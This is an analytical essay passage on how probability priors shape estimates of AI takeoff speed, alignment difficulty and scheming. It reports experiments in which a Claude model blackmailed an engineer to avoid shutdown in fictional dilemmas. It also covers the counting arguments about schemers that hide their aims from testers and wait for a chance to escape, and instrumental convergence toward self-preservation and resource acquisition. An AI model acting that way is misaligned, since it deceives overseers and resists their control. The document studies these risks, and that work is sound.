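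In the sensitivity analysis, the choice of prior matters most for the rate of efficiency growth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The scales chosen for the capability inputs matter much less, because the share of explosions would rise only from 49% to 56% even if the capability condition held in every draw.

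Researchers describe efficiency growth either as a rate per year or as the time it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. The two are inversely proportional, as speed and duration are. Tadepalli's range of 0.42 to 2.02 a year corresponds to halving times of about 20 months to 4 months. If research inputs grow at the central estimate of 0.86 a year, efficiency has to grow faster than that.

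| Quantity | Range | Threshold | Uniform | Log-uniform | Uniform on the reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed in the example | 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 | 81% | 58% | 33% |
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.86 | 73% | 54% | 35% |

The percentages are the chances of exceeding the threshold, calculated from the ranges alone. Neither Davidson and Houlden nor Tadepalli reports them. Data narrow the range for efficiency growth to a factor of about 5, compared with 100 in the invented example, and the gap between the two uniform priors shrinks from 82 percentage points to 37. That is still a large gap to result from a choice between two ways of writing down the same measurement.

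### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Tadepalli's model counts AI becoming better than the best humans at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency. But this skill is central to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), where Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues call it research taste. In that model, takeoff accelerates most strongly if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The team based its estimate of how fast taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

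With Lifland's median parameters, better taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, ten would take 26 months with Lifland's median parameters and about 3 months in the earlier model.

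Growth in compute can still bring AI to superintelligence when taste alone would not. The model gives a 26% chance that AI reaches superintelligence less than a year after coding is fully automated. Lifland adjusts for factors such as automated chip production and estimates 30%. In the example above, these figures would give chances of catastrophe of 23% and 25% respectively, between the results for the uniform prior on duration and the log-uniform prior.

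The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added the time needed to retrain AI models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. New evidence about research taste favored faster takeoffs. Lifland raised his median for the rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3. To allow for automated hardware research, a third forecaster capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. The result of this uniform prior depends on which four caps are included.

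Changing one parameter in the model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can also move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

### The assumed shape of growth

Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the parameters. Ord gives an example of why. In many models, capability A grows at a rate of k · Aᵖ. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody takes that literally, but it implies an extremely abrupt takeoff.

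A smooth prior on p therefore assigns no probability to anything between exponential growth and this kind of blow-up. Ord points out that this result depends mostly on the assumed formula. If the growth rate is A · ln A, for instance, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord also considers generation time, the time AI needs to complete one cycle of improving its successor. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while and then become exponential at a much faster rate than before.

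Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### How much speed matters for catastrophe

The 60% and 10% in the example are assumptions, and the difference between them can be disputed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments and supply chains could delay the effects of very capable AI on the physical world. AI might also speed up safety research, and defences could keep pace with attacks in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity.

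If the link from speed to catastrophe is weak, the choice between duration and speed matters little.

| Chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and if it is slow | Uniform on duration | Log-uniform | Uniform on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| 30% and 15% | 16% | 23% | 29% |
| 20% and 15% | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The gap between the probabilities of catastrophe under the two uniform priors is always 82% of the difference in risk between fast and slow takeoffs. The gap falls from 41 percentage points in the first row to 4 in the last, and would be zero if fast and slow takeoffs were equally dangerous.

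How large the difference should be depends partly on how much safety work people and AI systems can finish during takeoff and how much is needed. If AI does safety research a hundred times faster than people do, a six-month takeoff could contain 50 years of work at the human pace. That might be far more than enough or still too little, depending on how difficult alignment is.

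## Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is the amount of work needed before advanced AI reliably acts as its developers intend. Alignment fails if AI becomes dangerous before people and their AI systems have done that work. Estimating the probability of failure requires a prior on how much work is needed and an estimate of how much will get done in time, which depends partly on takeoff speed. Many arguments for a high probability of catastrophe depend on alignment failing, though failure might not lead to catastrophe, and people could still misuse aligned AI.

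Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Its examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, and writing down a concrete description of human values. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is hard, but people can estimate the cost fairly well because it repeats a known task many times.

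The model gives each problem a threshold D. Any amount of work below D achieves nothing, and D units solve the problem completely. Suppose D lies somewhere between x, the least work that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform prior over this range as a rough approximation, which has density 1/(D · ln(y/x)). The chance that z units of work are enough is the part of the prior that lies below z:

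P(success by z) = ∫ₓᶻ dD/(D · ln(y/x)) = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

Every doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success, as long as z stays inside the range.

Suppose alignment takes D units of work, where D is between 1 and 10,000 and a unit might be a year of a skilled researcher's time. Suppose also that 1,000 units get done before AI becomes dangerous. The range spans four factors of ten and the work done covers three of them, so a log-uniform prior on D gives a 25% chance of failure. A uniform prior on D gives 90%. One could also describe difficulty by 1/D, the share of the problem that one unit of work solves, and a uniform prior on that share gives about 0.1%.

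| Range of difficulty | Uniform on difficulty | Log-uniform | Uniform on share solved per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 90% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 99% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column seems implausible because it implies an even chance that two units of work are enough. The other two columns depend on the upper limit, and a limit of 10,000 is hard to defend over a limit of a million. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a million doubles the log-uniform figure and cuts the chance of success in the uniform column from 10% to 0.1%.

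Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who is really ignorant of the order of magnitude should put no more than 30% of the probability on any range from X to 10X. The log-uniform prior on 1 to 10,000 passes this test, with 25% for each factor of ten. The uniform prior fails because it puts 90% between 1,000 and 10,000. This is a decent argument for the log-uniform prior, though slightly circular, since a test framed in ratios will favour a prior that is flat in ratios.

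### The value of more work

The choice of prior also changes the estimated benefit of extra safety research. If difficulty lies between 1 and a million units of work, increasing the work done in time from 1,000 units to 10,000 lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 33% under the log-uniform prior, but only from 99.9% to 99% under the uniform prior.

AI systems that do alignment research could provide an increase of that size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. But public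 benchmarks already measure all ten failures, so the agents could measure whether a method worked. Problems that people cannot yet score, such as supervising an AI on tasks too hard for its supervisors, may account for most of the difficulty.

Knowledge of a problem's structure can also override the log-uniform prior. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it essentially an ignorance prior and gives COVID vaccines as an example. At the start of the pandemic, going from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of vaccinating the world, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about tasks with a large predictable part. If routine testing of AI systems uses 500 of the 1,000 units, only 500 remain for the unknown part, and in the 1 to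 10,000 example the log-uniform chance of failure rises from 25% to 33%. A slow method that was certain to work would cap the difficulty, but no alignment method is known to work at every level of capability.

### Work without success

People have already worked on alignment without solving it. Another commenter on the 2022 post estimated the technical research at about 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time years, and thought the field had since grown a lot. If 100 units of work have not solved the problem, its difficulty must be above 100. Ruling out lower values raises the chance that the problem is still unsolved after 1,000 units from 25% to 50% under the log-uniform prior, but only from 90% to 91% under the uniform prior, which gave little probability to an early success.

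One can also drop the upper limit. According to Cotton-Barratt, someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should use a prior that has the same shape at every scale, which means a power law. After z units without success, this becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds d is (z/d)ᵃ. Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The parameter a determines how fast the chance of very high difficulty falls. After 100 units without success, the chance of success by 1,000 is

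1 − (100/1,000)ᵃ

| a | Chance of success in the next doubling of work | By 1,000 units | By 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 37% |

With a = 1, the results nearly match Laplace's rule of succession, and in general a corresponds to the number of virtual successes in Davidson's framework. Removing the upper limit therefore still leaves an arbitrary choice, the value of a. Cotton-Barratt finds it hard to see how to derive a from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. He also thinks most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit for the difficulty than a value of a.

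The 2022 post's baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of work, or roughly a = 0.15. It argues that most problems people seriously consider are within a factor of ten of this baseline in either direction. Even if that is right, the chance of success per doubling could be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%. Over a tenfold increase in work, the range is 3% to nearly 100%.

Both ways of learning from failure assume that researchers would recognise success, which is doubtful for alignment. A method could already be good enough without anyone being able to prove it, and a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims could make them think they had succeeded.

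### Problems that have no solution in time

A Pareto distribution implies that enough work will always solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that his model assumes the task is possible. To relax this, reserve a probability q for the case where no realistic amount of work would succeed before AI becomes dangerous. If F is the chance of failure otherwise, then

P(failure) = q + (1 − q) · F

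With q = 10%, the probability in the original example rises from 25% to 33% under the log-uniform prior and from 90% to 91% under the uniform one. Unsuccessful work also raises q. After 100 units without success, q rises from 10% to 18% under the log-uniform prior but barely changes under the uniform one.

The more work is available, the more q matters. If AI systems could do 10,000 units in time, the original range would leave no other way to fail, and the probability of failure would equal q whichever prior one chose for the rest. One has to set q by judging whether the problem has a solution and whether anyone has an idea of how to find it, because no scale determines q. A commenter on the 2022 post cites a view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, that there was no promising approach to the core of the problem. Someone who agrees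 should choose a high q or a very low a, and will probably expect failure even if the supply of research grows a hundredfold.

### Scales with levels

Researchers tend to describe alignment difficulty with an ordered list of scenarios and rarely in units of work. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, in which safety problems range from easy to extremely difficult to address. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, drew this range as a line with landmarks, including building a steam engine and solving P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science.

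Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks scenarios by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI. At level 1, AI systems turn out well by default. Levels 2 and 3 require training on feedback from people or from other AI systems. At levels 4 and 5, AI systems help people supervise work they cannot judge alone, and at level 6 the supervisors also need tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. Level 7 requires experiments on potentially catastrophic systems. Level 8 requires a theory of how AI systems generalise, worked out in advance, because experiments would come too late or be too dangerous. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

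A reader with no opinion might give each of the ten levels a 10% probability. If developers can master everything up to level 5 in time, the chance of failure is 50%. But this depends on how finely Martin divided the list. Merging the two kinds of feedback training into one level, and the two kinds of AI-assisted supervision into another, leaves eight levels and raises the chance of failure to 63%. Merging levels 8 to 10 instead lowers it to 38%. Level 10 gets 10% only because the list has ten levels. Similarly, someone who gives Anthropic's three scenarios equal weight puts 33% on the pessimistic one only because there are three.

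Giving each level equal weight puts a uniform prior on the level number. The prior this implies on the amount of work depends on how much harder each level is than the one before. If each level took ten times as much work as the last, that prior would be close to log-uniform. Martin describes the scale as ordinal, meaning it gives only the order of the levels, and suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8.

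For example, suppose level 1 takes one unit of work and each level takes three times as much as the one before, except that levels 6 and 8 each take a hundred times as much. Level 5 takes 81 units and level 6 takes 8,100, so 1,000 units cover the first five levels. Equal weight per level gives a 50% chance of failure. Keeping 10% for level 10 and spreading the other 90% log-uniformly over the work gives 61%, while spreading that 90% uniformly gives over 99.9%. Raising the available work from 100 units to 8,000 lowers the chance of failure by 25 percentage points under the log-uniform prior, but doesn't change it under equal weight per level, because both amounts fall between levels 5 and 6.

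People who name different levels may also be trying to align different systems. Martin notes that some researchers, including Jan Leike, think it would be enough to align an AI that can take over alignment research, without finding a method that works at any level of intelligence. The required level can also rise as AI improves. Martin placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 and suggested that a somewhat better model might need level 5. Cotton-Barratt's fixed threshold doesn't allow for this. If the difficulty grows as fast as the amount of work done, more work may never be enough.

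### Evidence from alignment training in 2026

Experiments on current models can indicate which levels are too optimistic. An important question is whether alignment training generalises to situations unlike those in the training data. If it does, developers can prepare AI for dangers they have not foreseen. Otherwise, they may need to find and fix each failure separately, which takes far more work and might be impossible when the first failure is a catastrophe.

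*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined this using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

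A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked just as well. It used 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader alignment test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

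Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not help as broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test could have concluded that the problem was solved.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. This suggests that developers can influence how models generalise, but it also means that the amount of alignment training is a poor measure of progress.

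The outlook at Anthropic was still mixed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training carries over. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for developers to notice when training has failed.

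These findings are evidence against the easiest scenarios. Before Claude 4, Anthropic relied mostly on alignment training in ordinary conversations, which was no longer enough once models began to use tools and act on their own. The findings are much weaker evidence against the hardest scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested small and mid-sized models, have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

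The table below gives the chance of failure with 1,000 units of work under different readings of this evidence. The cut-offs are illustrative because none of the experiments measured difficulty in units of work.

| Reading of the evidence | Remaining range | Log-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rules out nothing | 1 to 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| It rules out the easiest cases | 100 to 1,000,000 | 75% | 99.9% |
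| It rules out the hardest cases | 1 to 10,000 | 25% | 90% |
| It rules out both | 100 to 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

The experiments seem to best support ruling out only the easiest cases, which raises the log-uniform figure to 75% and leaves the uniform figure unchanged. Evidence that ruled out both ends of the range would narrow it by a factor of 10,000 but return the log-uniform figure to 50%. Researchers would need evidence about the top of the range to lower the uniform figure much, and experiments on models that are not yet dangerous can provide only a little of it.

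Some arguments about misalignment are based on how many of a trained AI's possible goals would be dangerous, rather than on how much work is needed to align it.

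## Counting outcomes and counting goals

The simplest way to apply the principle of indifference is to list the possibilities and count them. This removes the need to choose a scale, but someone still has to decide what counts as one item, as with Martin's levels of alignment difficulty. People have used such counts to argue for both very low and very high probabilities of AI catastrophe.

### Lists of possible futures

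In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He noted that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and he thinks it was good on the whole that people went ahead with fire. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future" one might imagine. He also warned that destruction is easier to describe than a future world that works, so people who argue about the future for long enough become more pessimistic.

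In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Cowen gave no number, so Alexander guessed that he might see extinction as only one of a hundred possible futures, which would make its probability 1%.

Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium, settle on Venus or kill everyone. Someone who thinks of a hundred such stories and treats them as equally likely could put the danger at 1%, but thinking of a hundred more could lower it to 0.5%. Alexander objects that some stories are more specific than others, and that they aren't equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires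 them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years.

Alexander's rule is that we should give 50% to a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and that anyone who gives a different number must have a specific reason. He put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question a lot.

The 50% rule also depends on how one groups the outcomes, because it is based on a list of two items. In the table, each item on a list has the same probability.

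| Items on the list | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe; great benefits; little change | 33% |
| One kind of catastrophe; 99 other futures | 1% |
| Eleven kinds of catastrophe; the same 99 other futures | 10% |
| Nine kinds of catastrophe; people stay in control | 90% |

The rule contradicts itself when we apply it to several statements at once. AI could cause human extinction, permanently disempower people without killing them, or do neither. If we know nothing about any of the three and give each 50%, the total is 150%.

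Alexander's nonsense example hides this problem. Someone who doesn't know what "greeblic" means has no more reason to expect bloxors to be greeblic than not to be. But anyone who understands "AI causes human extinction" knows that it describes a narrower set of futures than its negation. The rule works well as a reply to Cowen, since ignorance alone cannot justify a low probability, but the rule cannot justify 50% either.

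### Default success and default failure

Lauro Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* gives another reason why uncertainty need not lower the estimate. Modern aviation is a default-success system, in which accidents are rare and usually need several things to go wrong together. A new computer program is a default-failure system. It often has several bugs, each of which is enough to crash it, so an engineer who doesn't fully understand the program should be less confident that it will work.

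Langosco has often heard people call a high probability of AI catastrophe overconfident because the future is hard to predict. In one conversation the two sides' estimates were 0.5% and about 10%, and in another they were 10% and 90%. He thinks the two sides mostly disagree about whether AI is a default-success or default-failure system, and that they may be equally uncertain about the future.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose someone's detailed picture of AI implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and they think the picture has an 80% chance of being right. If q is the chance of catastrophe when the picture is wrong, then

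P(catastrophe) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2q

This gives 79% if q is 1%, 89% if q is 50%, and 97% if q is 90%. Langosco describes similar reasoning that goes from 99% to 90%. He argues that most technical surprises would be bad, because safety plans that rest on wrong assumptions are unlikely to work. But surprises could also include stricter regulation or better methods for understanding what happens inside AI models.

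The uncertain person still has to choose q. A commenter on the post objects that nobody can conclude that failure is the default without assuming an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal, which is what sceptics dispute. Langosco agrees that one needs specific reasons to call AI a default-failure system, and that his post alone should not persuade a sceptic. One of the best-known reasons people give is a count of the goals an AI might have.

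### The counting argument for scheming

An AI is scheming if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. To do this, it must understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect that behaving well now will help it gain power. Scheming would be especially dangerous because the AI would be trying to hide its aims from the people testing it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the arguments for expecting this. Carlsmith assumes that developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. Suppose they reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model could score well because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer,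 by contrast, could want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and would collect the coins only to get through training.

Schemers therefore seem to far outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well. Under what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, SGD will probably produce a schemer unless we have some further reason to think otherwise. His "hazy" counting argument is only that a model could end up scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls the hazy version unprincipled but finds it more convincing.

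Carlsmith doubts the strict version because SGD may favour one type of model as a whole. He compares this to guessing which restaurant someone called Bob went to. In one version of the example, Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is equally likely. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes has some reason to use either count.

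Counting types of model in the same way would give schemers 25%, because the gold coin example has three other types. Carlsmith's own estimate is also 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks, but he says the number came from his gut after he weighed many other arguments.

Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large majority of schemer goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps of selection are enough to cancel this ratio, and training a large model may take more than a million steps. But the selection has to work against schemers specifically, and reward alone won't do that if schemers score as well as other models. Carlsmith hopes the extra reasoning schemers need will put them at a disadvantage.

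### The comparison with overfitting

The best-known attack on these arguments is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). It begins with a parallel argument about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network must compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more ways to overfit, and by the same reasoning SGD should nearly always produce an overfitted network.

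Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million of the functions that get all 992 examples right also get at least half of the other pairs right. Yet real networks learn to add pairs they have not seen. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually do better on new examples.

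SGD succeeds even though there are bad networks it could find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of the good networks that SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope then blame the principle of indifference. They cite the cube factory and Bertrand's chord paradoxes, and argue that coins and dice obey the principle only because people design or choose them to. The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle by restricting it to fundamental quantities, so that if X explains Y, one may spread probability evenly over X but not over Y.

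This restriction could save the counting argument for scheming if an AI's goals explain its behaviour, which the last part of the critique disputes. Belrose and Pope think that training produces many habits suited to particular situations, and that a "goal" is a description people give of the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit objective inside a system may not determine what the system does. For example, a hospital's AI might generate many plans for an operation and choose the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it generated enormous numbers of plans, it would probably find one that the second program wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It would be much less likely to find a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers.

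"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Its overfitting comparison is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, but it doesn't support a number that low, because rejecting a reason to expect scheming doesn't determine how likely scheming is. The 0.1% figure also depends on further claims about SGD, which the paper makes only briefly. One is that SGD favours functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape.

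### The replies

Carlsmith replied that giving substantial weight to overfitting would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. Suppose Bob went golfing last week, although his city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. This shows that Bob likes golf, but we learn little from it about where he eats. The success of neural networks on new data would lower the probability of scheming only if it showed that SGD tends to produce models with some property that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but selecting for it might favour schemers, since they can have very simple goals.

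He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and we know nothing else, most people would give each resident about a 0.1% probability of being the murderer, even though a town, unlike a die, isn't designed to make each outcome equally likely. Belrose and Pope had offered no other rule for such cases.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had proved theorems about when AI would seek power, made the related criticism that counting arguments count the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the number of functions of a given kind is weak evidence of how easily training will find one. A better argument would estimate what share of the possible settings leads to scheming, which is much harder. Turner concludes that counting provides almost no evidence that ordinary language-model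 training will produce schemers. He does not extend this conclusion to systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own, and he worries about people turning models into such agents. That exception matters more now that AI agents work on long tasks with little supervision.

### What to count

Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals is not well defined and needs a measure, or weighting. Belrose asks how anyone has found a non-arbitrary measure on the space of possible minds.

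The probability of a dangerous goal can depend heavily on which possibilities are treated as equally likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and twelve goals are consistent with its behaviour so far. Two are short-term goals, to complete today's orders and to get a good rating today. The other ten are to keep as many as possible of one kind of object forever, with a different kind for each goal, from boxes to paperclips. These ten long-term goals are dangerous. If each goal is equally likely, the chance of a dangerous one is 83%. If we first ask whether the AI cares about the distant future and treat yes and no as equally likely, the chance is 50%. Adding 990 more kinds of object raises the first figure to 99.8% and leaves the second unchanged.

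Goals that differ by degree raise the same problem as the duration and speed of takeoff. Suppose an AI cares about the future up to some horizon between one day and 100 years, and is dangerous if the horizon exceeds one year. The probability that it is dangerous is 99% under a uniform prior on the horizon, 44% under a log-uniform prior, and 0.3% under a uniform prior on the horizon's reciprocal, which is the rate at which the AI discounts the future.

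Evan Hubinger, who has long argued that scheming is a serious risk, agreed that nobody should count functions. He prefers to count the programs that could produce the behaviour. Suppose a program is a string of 100 bits, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. Fitting a straight line to some data takes 20 bits. There are also 2³⁰ rules, about a billion, that memorise the data, and each takes 60 bits. Counting functions gives the straight line a probability of about one in a billion. But 2⁸⁰ programs fit the line and 2⁴⁰ × 2³⁰ = 2⁷⁰ memorise the data, so counting programs gives the line a probability of about 99.9%.

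Counting programs avoids the false prediction about overfitting. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's post, points out that counting programs also makes counting and simplicity equivalent, because a simpler program leaves more bits free to vary. He thinks the count still favours schemers, since a program can leave the goal to chance if almost any goal would lead to scheming.

To see what this implies, suppose it takes g bits to specify a goal that makes a model score well without scheming, and c bits to specify the extra reasoning that a schemer needs. If everything else about the programs is the same, the share of schemers is

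1/(1 + 2^(c − g))

Schemers make up 99.9% of the programs if specifying the goal takes 10 bits more than the extra reasoning, and 0.1% if it takes 10 bits fewer. The two cases differ by 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text.

Nobody knows c and g nearly that accurately. Carlsmith estimates that a model with a trillion weights needs at most about a million of them to represent a concept such as honesty. A schemer also needs such concepts to get through training, so a simpler goal may save very little. He guesses that the burden of extra reasoning outweighs this saving, which would favour non-schemers. He thinks schemers are most likely to arise if SGD lands on a suitable goal early in training and then gets stuck there.

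A prior based on program length also rests on a form of indifference. A reply in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* derives the standard prior by treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that a program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The lengths depend on the programming language, and SGD does not generate programs from random bits.

A more realistic way to count would be to draw a network's weights at random, many times, and keep the networks that do well in training. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that SGD behaves roughly like this in some cases. Hubinger also likes this kind of count, but says it is hard to connect to something as complex as deception.

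| What gets equal weight | Overfitting | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal on a list in words | no prediction | almost certain if the list is long |
| Each function that fits the training data | almost certain, which is false | almost impossible |
| Each bit of a program | unlikely | depends on c and g |
| Each setting of the weights | unlikely in the cases studied | unknown |

Counting functions gives scheming a probability near zero, because nearly all functions produce noise on new inputs, and a model that produces noise cannot carry out a plan. People who count goals avoid this result by assuming that the AI is competent and has a goal.

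### Randomly drawn desires

A random goal is dangerous only if it leads to dangerous behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that very different goals give an AI reasons to do the same things, such as protecting itself, preserving its goals and acquiring resources. J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim, known as instrumental convergence, using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

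Gallow represents an AI's desires with a function D that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. He calls desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions. First, every outcome has the same expected value of D. Second, the probabilities are symmetric around that value. Third, learning how much the AI likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes the rest.

Under these conditions the AI is equally likely to prefer option A to option B or B to A, for any two options in a one-off decision. This does not make every option equally likely to be the best of three or more. The AI values option A at

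∑ D(W) · P(W)

where P(W) is the probability of outcome W if it chooses A. If D is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of this sum is σ · √∑P(W)². Averaging over many outcomes makes extreme values less likely, so an option with a predictable result is more likely to come out on top (and also more likely to come out last).

For example, suppose one option has a guaranteed outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes. The standard deviation is σ for the first option and σ/2 for each of the others. The AI then chooses the first option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time.

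Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards actions that leave more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an AI to preserve its goals.

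The result again depends on what one counts. Suppose an AI can choose among ten complete plans, nine of which begin with acquiring resources. If all ten are equally likely to be best, it acquires resources 90% of the time, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Critics say this is what instrumental convergence means. Gallow accepts that more plans begin with acquiring resources, but says they also tend to leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger in a particular decision.

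The third condition also seems unrealistic. It implies that an AI that loves a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than any other AI to love a world with a million and one. Gallow says that objections should target his probabilities over desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead.

### What training selects

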